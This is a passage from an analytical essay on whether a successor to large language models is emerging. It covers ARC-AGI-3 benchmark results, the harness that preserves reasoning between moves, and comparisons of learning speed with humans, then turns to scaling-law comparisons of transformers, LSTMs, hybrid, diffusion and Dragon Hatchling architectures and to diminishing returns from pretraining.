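|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
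| 3 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | not finished | 0 |

On level 3, (15/12)² is 1.56, which the cap reduces to 1.15. The weighted scores add up to 8.26 out of 15, so the game score is 55%. If the AI had also finished level 5 in 30 actions, its game score would have been 88%.

To save money, testers stop a frontier model once it has used five times as many actions as humans on a level. A level finished just within that limit scores 4%. If a model's total score is 0.5%, the levels it finished therefore carry at most an eighth of the weight, so a score that low reflects failure to understand the rules more than slow learning.

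The human figure for each level is the median among the people who finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. The change added only about half a percentage point to typical scores. The median is still a demanding standard, because many people don't finish. ARC Prize released recordings of 342 attempts at its public games by members of the public, who were playing for the first time in a San Francisco testing centre. They completed the whole game in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. From the same recordings, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

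### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. About a month later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Replays in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* illustrate what went wrong. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan for copying the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for a simulation of falling sand.

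Clearing a level could make things worse by reinforcing a mistaken belief. In another game, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model still cleared it in 37 actions. On the second level, which required the player to push shapes into place, the model kept acting on that belief and made no progress. Anyone reading these replays in May could reasonably have concluded that LLMs lacked some basic ability to learn from experience.

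GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. Opus 5 had begun to turn the games into algebra, much as GPT-6 Astra later did.

Astra followed in early September. On the semi-private games, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with the second harness and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

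| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%, probably |

The December figures come from Faisal, apart from the last, which ARC Prize lists without naming the harness.

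Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that machines would continue to trail people in action efficiency. Its staff thought an AI might eventually finish the games but would have to explore much more than a person. But the frontier models mostly either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played it about as efficiently as people did. An LLM had passed a test of learning speed that was supposed to be especially hard for LLMs.

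Learning these games as fast as people is no longer a good sign that another kind of AI is overtaking large language models. Early in 2026, an observer might have given a 50% chance that some system would do this if a shift was under way and a 5% chance if it wasn't, for a likelihood ratio of 10. We now know that the result can appear without a shift, so a new architecture that merely repeated it would be poor evidence of one.

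### Keeping the model's reasoning between moves

Much of the argument about Astra concerned the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had played under different conditions. The fair comparison is between 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an eightfold increase in under two months.

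The standard harness passes the model's visible reply from one move to the next and discards its private reasoning. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 screens, but a game can easily take hundreds of actions. A person playing under these rules would forget every thought after each key press and have to rely on their written notes.

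When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones, though some coverage compared the two models' scores.

Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest that memory was the main problem. With the preserving harness and reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7%. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and, surprisingly, only 17.5% with reasoning set to low, possibly because without private reasoning the model does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

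François Chollet accepts the preserving harness as legitimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but not to general settings that every customer can use. That distinction seems right for comparing learning speed. Human testers kept their memories between moves, so the comparison is fairer if the model keeps its own.

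*ARC-AGI-3* describes a custom harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Its designers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of up to 100% on the public games, which harness designers could study as they worked.

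Still, some of these systems use quite general methods. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. This is close to what EMPA does, except that an LLM proposes the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% with this method in July, with the stronger model replaying the games that the weaker one did badly on. Those older models evidently had enough knowledge to learn the games but needed help organising their observations. The idea came from neurosymbolic AI, but the LLM did the work for which earlier theory-based agents had used a hand-made language.

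### What Astra had already learned

The strongest objection to calling Astra a fast learner is that it did most of its learning before the test. Action efficiency counts only experience on the new task. OpenAI hasn't published how much data it trained Astra on, but the total is presumably at least the tens of trillions of tokens used to train smaller open models.

| Learner | Experience on a new game | Earlier experience | Computation |
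|---|---|---|---|
| Adult tester | Typically 7 minutes of play | A lifetime | A brain running on about 20 watts |
| GPT-6 Astra | About half the person's actions per level | Enormous but unpublished | About $315 of computing per game |
| BBF | 100,000 actions | None | Eight updates per action |
| AXIOM | 10,000 actions | None, but many built-in assumptions | Cheap updates without gradient descent |

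Astra is ahead of people in the first column and probably far behind them in the other two. ARC Prize spent about $13 per game on testers before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that the electricity a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Some of Astra's earlier experience may also have been closely related to the test. Astra came out five months after ARC-AGI-3, which was long enough for a lab to generate thousands of similar games and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* had warned about this. ARC Prize made the hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones, so simple memorising wouldn't work, but a model could still have learned a general skill at small grid games with unstated goals. Models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% within ten weeks of Astra's release. All three labs may have prepared for the test, or ordinary progress may have brought their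 models to about the same point.

Scores within one family of models are slightly better evidence for the second explanation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller model, scored 2.8% nine days later. The gap between them on ARC-AGI-2 was much narrower, at 83.9% and 61.3%. If practice on lookalike games were enough, it should have helped the smaller model more. But Anthropic may not have given Haiku the same training, and checking that would require the company's records.

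### Games with fixed rules

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, the possible actions are few, and every level has a definite end. A single observation can therefore settle a question, such as whether a blue block stops when it lands on a red one.

Few skills outside games can be learned by inferring exact rules. Someone learning to sell houses may do everything right and still lose the customer, so they learn very little from one failure and have to judge from many noisy cases which habits help. Being superb at inferring exact rules does not guarantee being good at this kind of judgment. Physical skills are harder still to learn because a small error in a movement changes what happens next. A teenager usually learns to drive in tens of hours, whereas Waymo's system has needed millions of miles.

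This weakens Astra's score as evidence about LLMs, but it weakens AXIOM's and EMPA's scores at least as much. Their games are also small and orderly, and EMPA was given the kinds of rules to expect in advance. A rival that learned a noisy physical task as quickly as a teenager would be much stronger evidence than another win in a grid game.

### Learning that ends with the game

Astra doesn't change its parameters while it plays. Everything it learns about a game is in its context, the text available to it. Researchers call this in-context learning. That text is gone when the game ends, so Astra starts over the next time it plays the same game, unless someone has saved its notes.

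This makes no difference to the ARC-AGI-3 score, because each game lasts minutes or hours and the context can hold what matters. It makes a large difference in a job, where an employee absorbs thousands of small facts and habits over a year that nobody wrote down. An LLM would have to keep them as text and find the right ones when needed, and summarising a long history loses some of it. Silver and Byrnes both expect the rival to keep learning in its parameters, so they could reasonably say that ARC-AGI-3 never tested what they had in mind.

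It's unclear how much this matters, since good notes can replace a lot of memory. When testers let Astra run code, it wrote its own software libraries for complicated games, and a model could keep such a library for years. A better test is whether experience in one game helps a model learn the next one faster. People do this all the time, and an LLM with a growing store of notes might too.

One entry on ARC Prize's community leaderboard carries learned weights from game to game. Its reported score on the public games was 63.1% in May 2026, when verified frontier models scored under 1% on the hidden ones. This score alone doesn't show that the learned weights helped, because simpler approaches also did well. An agent that searched its game logs with code had a reported score of 50.2% in March, and a harness with a single memory file had one of 43.9% in April. Isolating the effect of the weights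 would require running the same system with the learning switched off.

### What people bring to a new game

People also bring prior knowledge to these games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple platform game so that ladders no longer looked like ladders or monsters like monsters, but kept the rules the same. People needed about two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the redrawn version, so much of their apparent learning speed on the original came from what they already knew.

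ARC-AGI-3 removes some of that advantage. Its designers avoid letters, keys, flowers and conventions such as green meaning "go". But the games rely on ideas such as solid objects and goals, which human testers have used since infancy, and most testers have probably played video games as well. An LLM has to learn these ideas from text, or from images if it trained on any.

Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, based on 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly 2 megabytes per second. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is a similar amount of data at about four bytes per token. But raw bytes probably exaggerate how much experience people need, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason well.

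### How much text a child hears

The comparison is more direct for language, because children and language models both learn from words. A child has usually heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3's training text contains roughly 27 trillion, about 270,000 times that number.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much of that excess is necessary. Since 2023, entrants have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. In one test, the model is given pairs of nearly identical sentences and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one in each pair. Hu, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, got about 86% of these pairs right when trained on 100 million words and 81% when trained on 10 million. Individual people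 agree with the intended answer about 89% of the time.

GPT-BERT is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Its result suggests that learning grammar from a child's amount of language doesn't require a new kind of AI. But the same model, trained on 100 million words, scored only about 58% on a test of basic facts about things such as space, materials and social relations, where guessing would score 50%. Any thirteen-year-old knows that a ball rolls off a sloping table, though the training text may rarely mention it because people can see it for themselves.

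If missing experience of the world is the reason, adding pictures should help. BabyLM had a track for models trained on images as well as text, but in 2024 no entry in it beat the organisers' own baselines. So a child seems to get something from looking at the world that current methods don't extract from captioned images, at least at this scale. LeCun's or Byrnes's approach might close this gap. Astra's success hasn't closed it, because Astra relies on training with vastly more data instead.

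In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute also tended to do better. Going over the same text repeatedly makes up for some of the missing data, as it does for BBF on Atari. Since a child hears most sentences once, the organisers limited entrants in 2025 to ten passes through the text.

### A fairer test of learning speed

An experimenter would have to control what each system learned beforehand to tell whether one learns better or was just better prepared. The simplest way is to train a rival and an ordinary transformer from random parameters on the same material, say 100 million words and 1,000 hours of recorded video. Both would then play games designed after their training had ended.

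If the rival needs 40 actions to learn the falling-block game and the transformer needs 4,000, prior experience can't explain the rival's hundredfold advantage on that game, since both had the same. If the transformer needs 60, their prior experience explains most of the rival's efficiency. The experimenter would also have to give both systems the same compute per action, or test them at several amounts, because one might learn in fewer actions by doing more computation for each.

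Some of the games should involve chance, so that one observation isn't enough to establish a rule. After fifty games, the experimenter could delete both systems' notes and contexts and give them a fifty-first game. A system that had learned in its parameters would still play faster than it did at the beginning, while one that had learned only in its context would not.

No published result comes close to this. The most similar attempt is the contest agent that trained only on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but it did badly, and nobody trained a transformer on the same games for comparison. AXIOM's tests control for experience and compute, but they use only games from its own developer. A good result in a test properly matched for experience and compute would be much harder to attribute to better LLMs or better software around them than any result on the current leaderboards.

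## Better returns on compute at several sizes

Text prediction allows the kind of matched test that games still lack. Experimenters can train two architectures from random parameters on the same text and count the operations each one uses. Researchers have published many such comparisons, including one that covers about 1,700 trained models.

A comparison at a single size doesn't show whether an architecture's advantage will hold at larger sizes. Suppose a new architecture reaches a transformer's loss with half the compute in a $1,000 run. A lab about to spend $100 million needs to know whether it would still save half. If the saving had grown from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold to twofold over runs costing $10, $100 and $1,000, the lab could reasonably hope to save more than half. If it had shrunk from fivefold to threefold to twofold over the same runs, the lab would have reason to expect a smaller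 saving.

### When two loss curves cross

Loss usually falls by about the same percentage each time compute rises tenfold, a pattern researchers describe with a power law. In the version below, C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's compute, a is the loss of that run, and b sets how quickly the loss falls. With b at 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%.

```
established method:   L1 = a1·C^(−b1)
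new method:           L2 = a2·C^(−b2)

The losses are equal at the crossing point C*:

a1·C*^(−b1) = a2·C*^(−b2)
C*^(b2−b1)  = a2/a1
C*          = (a2/a1)^(1/(b2−b1))
```

A new method that starts out worse can overtake an established one only if its scaling exponent is larger. Suppose its loss is 50% higher at the smallest size and its exponent is 0.07, against 0.05 for the established method. The two losses are then equal at 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁸, times the smallest size.

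| Compute, in multiples of the smallest run | Established method's loss | New method's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 640 million | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 billion | 0.63 | 0.60 |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, the new method is still 31% worse, and anyone looking only at that size would drop it. If the smallest run took 10¹⁸ operations, the new method would catch up at 6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 700 times the estimated compute used to pretrain NVARC's small Qwen3 model.

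Small errors in the exponents can move the crossing point by orders of magnitude. If each exponent is off by 0.001, in opposite directions, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 1 × 10⁸ to 6 × 10⁹. With errors of 0.0025, the range is 1 × 10⁷ to 5 × 10¹¹. An error of 0.0025 is easy to make, since misjudging the loss of the largest run by 1.7% is enough to cause it when the runs span a thousandfold range of compute. A gap that narrows steadily over the measured sizes is still useful evidence, but a predicted date or size for the crossing is very unreliable.

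### How transformers pulled away from LSTMs

The LSTM, an older recurrent network, reads text one token at a time and stores what it may need later in a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters but fell behind on the later ones, so a test on short passages would not have shown the difference.

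In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how the transformer and the LSTM improved with more compute. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated the gap at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs.

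The two fitted curves meet at about 10¹³ operations, according to the crossing formula. One of the L4 chips used in the ARC contest could do that many in less than a tenth of a second. Transformers were therefore ahead at any size worth training, but a researcher who worked only with tiny models would have seen a useful improvement with little idea of how large it would become.

Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave the same modest saving at every size. A modern transformer and one with several parts from around 2017 had nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089. Because the savings overlapped, a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding up a rival's announced improvements to judge how close it is will probably overstate its progress in the same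 way.

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale and 3,360-fold at 2023 scale. They attributed 88% of the larger gain (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between parameters and data. On their account, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from labs building larger models, which increased the benefit of a few old ideas.

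The 3,360-fold total is a long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, about 1/65,000 of the compute they project to. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also let that loss vary, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The claim that the benefit grew with size is much safer than any particular total.

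The claim also covers only one old design, the plain single-layer LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues used. They acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs nearly as much as transformers. A modernised LSTM does far better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), by the design's own developers, reports lower loss than transformers for the same compute, in models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Two ways to misjudge a small model

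The more familiar mistake is to trust a gain that later vanishes. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. The table gives the loss for five of them. Compute varies somewhat within each column, so small differences in loss mean little.

| Architecture | Tiny | Base | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
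| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Dynamic convolutions | 2.46 | 1.90 | 1.82 | not given |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not given |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

Dynamic convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours, matched the transformer at the smallest size but were far behind at the large size. The Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that needs less compute, was already behind at the smallest size and improved little as it grew. Of the ten architectures, the plain transformer improved fastest with compute, although it was not the best at every size.

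A rival can also match a transformer's loss and still do worse on tasks. A large model built from a simpler kind of convolution had almost the same loss as the base-sized transformer, 1.76 against 1.75. But after further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 65.6 and the transformer scored 74.0. Judging a rival therefore requires a curve of its task scores as well as its loss curve.

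The opposite mistake is to dismiss a method that would have worked. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than the standard one at small sizes but better at large ones, and nobody would find out without paying for the large runs. This favours the leading labs and makes it harder to see a shift early in the work of a university group.

The Switch Transformer shows that a method can look bad at large sizes too. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides a layer into many small networks and uses only a few for each token. Tay and colleagues found that it had one of the worst slopes, and their largest version did worse than the next largest, though they warned that they had scaled it up badly. Today the design is common. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open model with 535 billion parameters that uses 8 of 384 experts for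 each token. Someone who judged mixtures of experts by their slope in 2022 would have rejected a good method because nobody had yet worked out how to scale it.

### Mixing recurrence with attention

State-space models and other modern recurrent designs keep the LSTM's fixed-size memory but can process a whole passage in parallel during training. That memory is still a limitation, because a recurrent model may overwrite a phone number from page 3 of a contract before the number is needed on page 40, while a transformer can look it up. Transformers are weak at tasks where each step changes the result of the last, such as following a ball under three cups through a long series of swaps.

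Hybrid models contain both attention and recurrent layers. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made the best large comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer, with recurrent layers. After each token, a recurrent layer fades its memory slightly and rewrites the part related to the new token.

Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer. Compute fell by the same proportions, so the hybrid was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient. On a long-document test with 64,000 tokens of context, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. With a different method of extending the context, the hybrid scored 85.0. Its results on code were worse than Olmo 3's after pretraining and slightly better after the next stage of training. Merrill and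 colleagues also changed a few settings besides the layers, so the layers may not account for all of the differences.

Merrill and colleagues' smaller, more tightly controlled runs also favoured the hybrids, and they conclude that hybrids scale better than transformers during pretraining. They argue on theoretical grounds that an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should learn more efficiently, even on tasks that don't need the extra power. At 7 billion parameters, though, the hybrids' advantage is far smaller than the lead Gundlach and colleagues estimated for transformers over LSTMs. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as the earlier study estimated, a saving of 1.5 to 2 times equals five to eight months of ordinary progress.

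### Writing several words at once

Diffusion language models, the type that the ARChitects used in the 2025 ARC contest, fill in several blanked-out tokens at a time, in whatever order is easiest, so they can write faster than an ordinary LLM. But until recently they seemed to need far too much compute to train, because a widely cited study found that they needed 16 times as much as an ordinary LLM to reach the same loss.

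Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained those 1,700 models at five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. They found a 17.8-fold compute gap with the older scoring method, which averages over random orders of filling in the blanks that the models never use in practice. Scoring the same models in the order they do use lowered the gap to 12.8-fold, so the older method accounted for almost a third of the original gap.

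The remaining reductions came from changing the model. In one version, the model writes blocks of text from left to right and fills in each block by diffusion. With blocks of 32 tokens, this reduced the gap to 9.6-fold. A network design that needs less compute lowered it to 7.8-fold, and shrinking the blocks to four tokens lowered it to 3.0-fold. A model with blocks of one token would be an ordinary LLM, so the diffusion models closed part of the gap by becoming more like LLMs, and they lost some of their speed as a result.

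The original full-text diffusion model has a fitted exponent of 0.0659, slightly better than the ordinary LLM's 0.0618. By the crossing formula, it would overtake the LLM at about 4 × 10³⁶ operations, trillions of times the compute used for NVARC's Qwen3 model. If each exponent were off by 0.001 and the losses at the smallest budget stayed the same, the crossing could fall anywhere between 6 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10⁵³ operations. Wang and colleagues sensibly interpreted the gap only within the range they had measured.

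Other findings about the slopes are more favorable to diffusion. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks, might eventually scale better than ordinary LLMs. This inference relies partly on an earlier finding that blank-filling models scale about as well as LLMs, and the new fit used models with at most 570 million parameters. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) found 14- to 27-fold gaps for several kinds of diffusion, with loss falling at about the same rate as for LLMs. Those gaps are probably too large because the paper used the older kind of scoring, but similar slopes would mean that extra compute does not close them.

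### The Dragon Hatchling

An architecture from the company Pathway sounds much more like a rival. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of simulated neurons, only about 5% of which are active at a time. As the network processes text, connections between neurons that fire one after another grow stronger, a rule neuroscientists call Hebbian learning. These changing connections serve as its working memory. Gradient descent sets a second group of connections during training, as in any LLM, and these stay fixed during use.

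Kosowski and colleagues report that the Dragon Hatchling matches a GPT-2-style transformer at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters when both are trained on the same data. In the translation test they plot, only a version with extra gating matched the transformer at every size. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so matching its design is a modest achievement.

More seriously, the comparison matched parameters and data but not compute. All the Dragon Hatchling's layers share one set of parameters, so a ten-layer model uses each parameter about ten times per token, while an ordinary transformer uses each one once. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers with shared parameters look slightly better for their size because they do more computation per parameter. Sparse activity could save some of that computation, but nobody has published a comparison at equal compute.

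In SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, a small outside replication, the Dragon Hatchling had a clearly lower loss than four other architectures at 25, 50 and 100 million parameters. But its loss rose with size, from 2.60 to 2.74 on one of the two chips used, so these runs are not evidence that it scales well. All the models had also barely begun to learn after 4,000 training steps. They predicted text one byte at a time, and the transformer's loss of about 3.2 is roughly what a program would get by using only the frequency of each letter.

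*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that a later version of the Dragon Hatchling solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Pathway says that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, replicated the result. That cost is low, though Vakde's ordinary transformer solved 44% for about $0.0017 per puzzle, including training. BDH-CQ is a single model with 150 million parameters, and its developers leave scaling it up for later. The design is interesting, but there will be almost no evidence on whether it gives better returns on compute until someone trains it at several sizes and counts the operations.

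### Why these models are still LLMs

| Alternative | What the test held equal | Range | Result against a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | Compute | 80 million to 7 billion parameters | Lower loss |
| Olmo Hybrid | Nearly everything but the layers | 7 billion parameters | Same loss with 35% less compute |
| Diffusion, blocks of four | Compute | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations | Needs 3.0 times the compute |
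| Dragon Hatchling | Parameters and data | 10 million to 1 billion parameters | About the same loss |

All four learn by gradient descent to predict missing or upcoming text. The architecture determines how the network computes its prediction from the text it has seen, but doesn't change where its knowledge comes from. A lab could put hybrid layers into its next model, keep the same training text and reinforcement learning, and get an LLM that costs less to train and run. Byrnes, Silver and LeCun instead want to change what the system learns from, or its learning rule.

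Architecture still matters. LSTM language models also predicted text, and replacing them with transformers did more for AI than most changes of method have. Another change of that size would give whoever found it an enormous lead, but the result would still be an LLM, so it wouldn't undermine a plan that assumed LLMs would remain the leading kind of AI.

A system that doesn't predict text is harder to put on these graphs. LeCun's JEPA predicts its own abstract descriptions, so its loss is in different units from an LLM's, and a learner in the style of AlphaZero has no text loss. The cleanest curves are therefore for the alternatives most similar to LLMs. To compare a more different system with an LLM, researchers would have to measure how much compute each needs to reach the same score on a task both can attempt, and repeat this at several sizes.

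### What the leading labs adopt

A lab that builds its main model on a new architecture has usually tested it at sizes that outsiders can't afford, and is risking an expensive training run on the results. The decision is therefore strong evidence that the architecture works. But this sign appears late, after the lab has finished most of the research, and labs that keep their designs secret can delay it further.

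Some developers have adopted hybrids, which mix attention with recurrence. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear as examples. However, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, which finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, uses attention in every layer. In three quarters of those layers, attention covers only the last 2,048 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaced layers of this kind.

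A lab's refusal to switch to a new design is weak evidence against a small advantage. Tay and colleagues thought the risk of an unfamiliar design might explain why most leading models stay close to the plain transformer, and using a third less compute may not justify that risk. Labs would have a much stronger reason to switch to a design that needed only a tenth of the compute, so if such a result were public and well reproduced but still no lab reported switching, that would be a reason to doubt it.

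### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle bet another, Sasha Rush, that on January 1, 2027, "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. They agreed on the date and the wording years ahead, so neither can decide afterwards that some other result was what mattered.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win, because no leading lab is known to have given up attention. The forecasts are surprisingly far apart. Traders in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager, gave the proposition a 64% chance, up from 56% earlier. The 16 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* put the probability at 90%. Both forecasts may be old, but some of the doubt is probably about the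 wording. One trader asked what would happen with hybrids such as Jamba. If Olmo Hybrid's design led every benchmark, Frankle could point out that it still contains attention, and Rush could reply that three quarters of its attention layers were gone.

Counting layers would have settled that, for example by classing a model as transformer-like if at least half of the layers that combine information between tokens use attention. The bet would still be about the design of language models, so even great progress in a brain-like system that did not use text might not affect it.

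A bet about such a rival might be that, by January 1, 2029, an outside group will publish results for a system that never trained on predicting text, at four or more sizes covering a thousandfold range of compute. At every size, the system must need at most a tenth of the compute that the best LLM recipe needs for the same score on a test agreed on today, and this advantage must not shrink as the systems grow. These conditions would exclude a design like dynamic convolutions, whose advantage shrinks with size, and a developer's single lucky run.

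## Diminishing returns to pretraining

A rival would overtake LLMs more easily if LLMs stopped improving. Researchers expect each improvement from pretraining to take more compute than the one before, and they have a formula for how much more. So a small improvement from a very expensive new model doesn't by itself show that pretraining has reached its limit, although people have announced that limit several times since 2024, usually on that evidence.

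### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L      loss on unseen text
E      loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data
N      number of parameters
D      number of training tokens
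A, B   constants that set the size of each term
α, β   exponents that set how quickly each term shrinks
```

The loss is a kind of average surprise. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 25%, the loss on the word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or 1.39. Averaging over many words gives L, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

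E is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. For instance, many names could follow "Yesterday I met". The second term is the loss from the network being too small, and the third is the loss from having too little training data. More compute can remove only these two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Using ten times as many parameters therefore divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and using ten times as much data divides the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Doing both roughly halves the reducible loss but takes about 100 times the compute, because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

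The table applies their fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7) to four models. The costs assume the same price per operation as the earlier estimate for NVARC's Qwen3 model. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Parameters | Tokens | Cost | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $160 | 0.89 | 2.58 | 8% |
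| 10 billion | 200 billion | $16,000 | 0.44 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $1.6 million | 0.22 | 1.91 | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | $160 million | 0.11 | 1.80 | 17% |

Going from the first model to the second costs about $16,000 and lowers the loss by 0.45, while going from the third to the fourth costs about $160 million and lowers it by 0.11. The law therefore predicts diminishing returns, so a small gain from an enormous training run doesn't show that the law has failed.

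A small reduction in loss can still matter a lot. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are easy to predict from the ones before. A few require the model to find the next step of the argument, and predicting those better hardly lowers the average loss.

Pretraining has stalled only if the loss ends up above the predicted curve. If the $160 million run finished with a loss of 1.80, pretraining would be on track, but at 1.88 the lab would have paid that much for a result that should have cost about $4.5 million.

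### Loss, scores and usefulness

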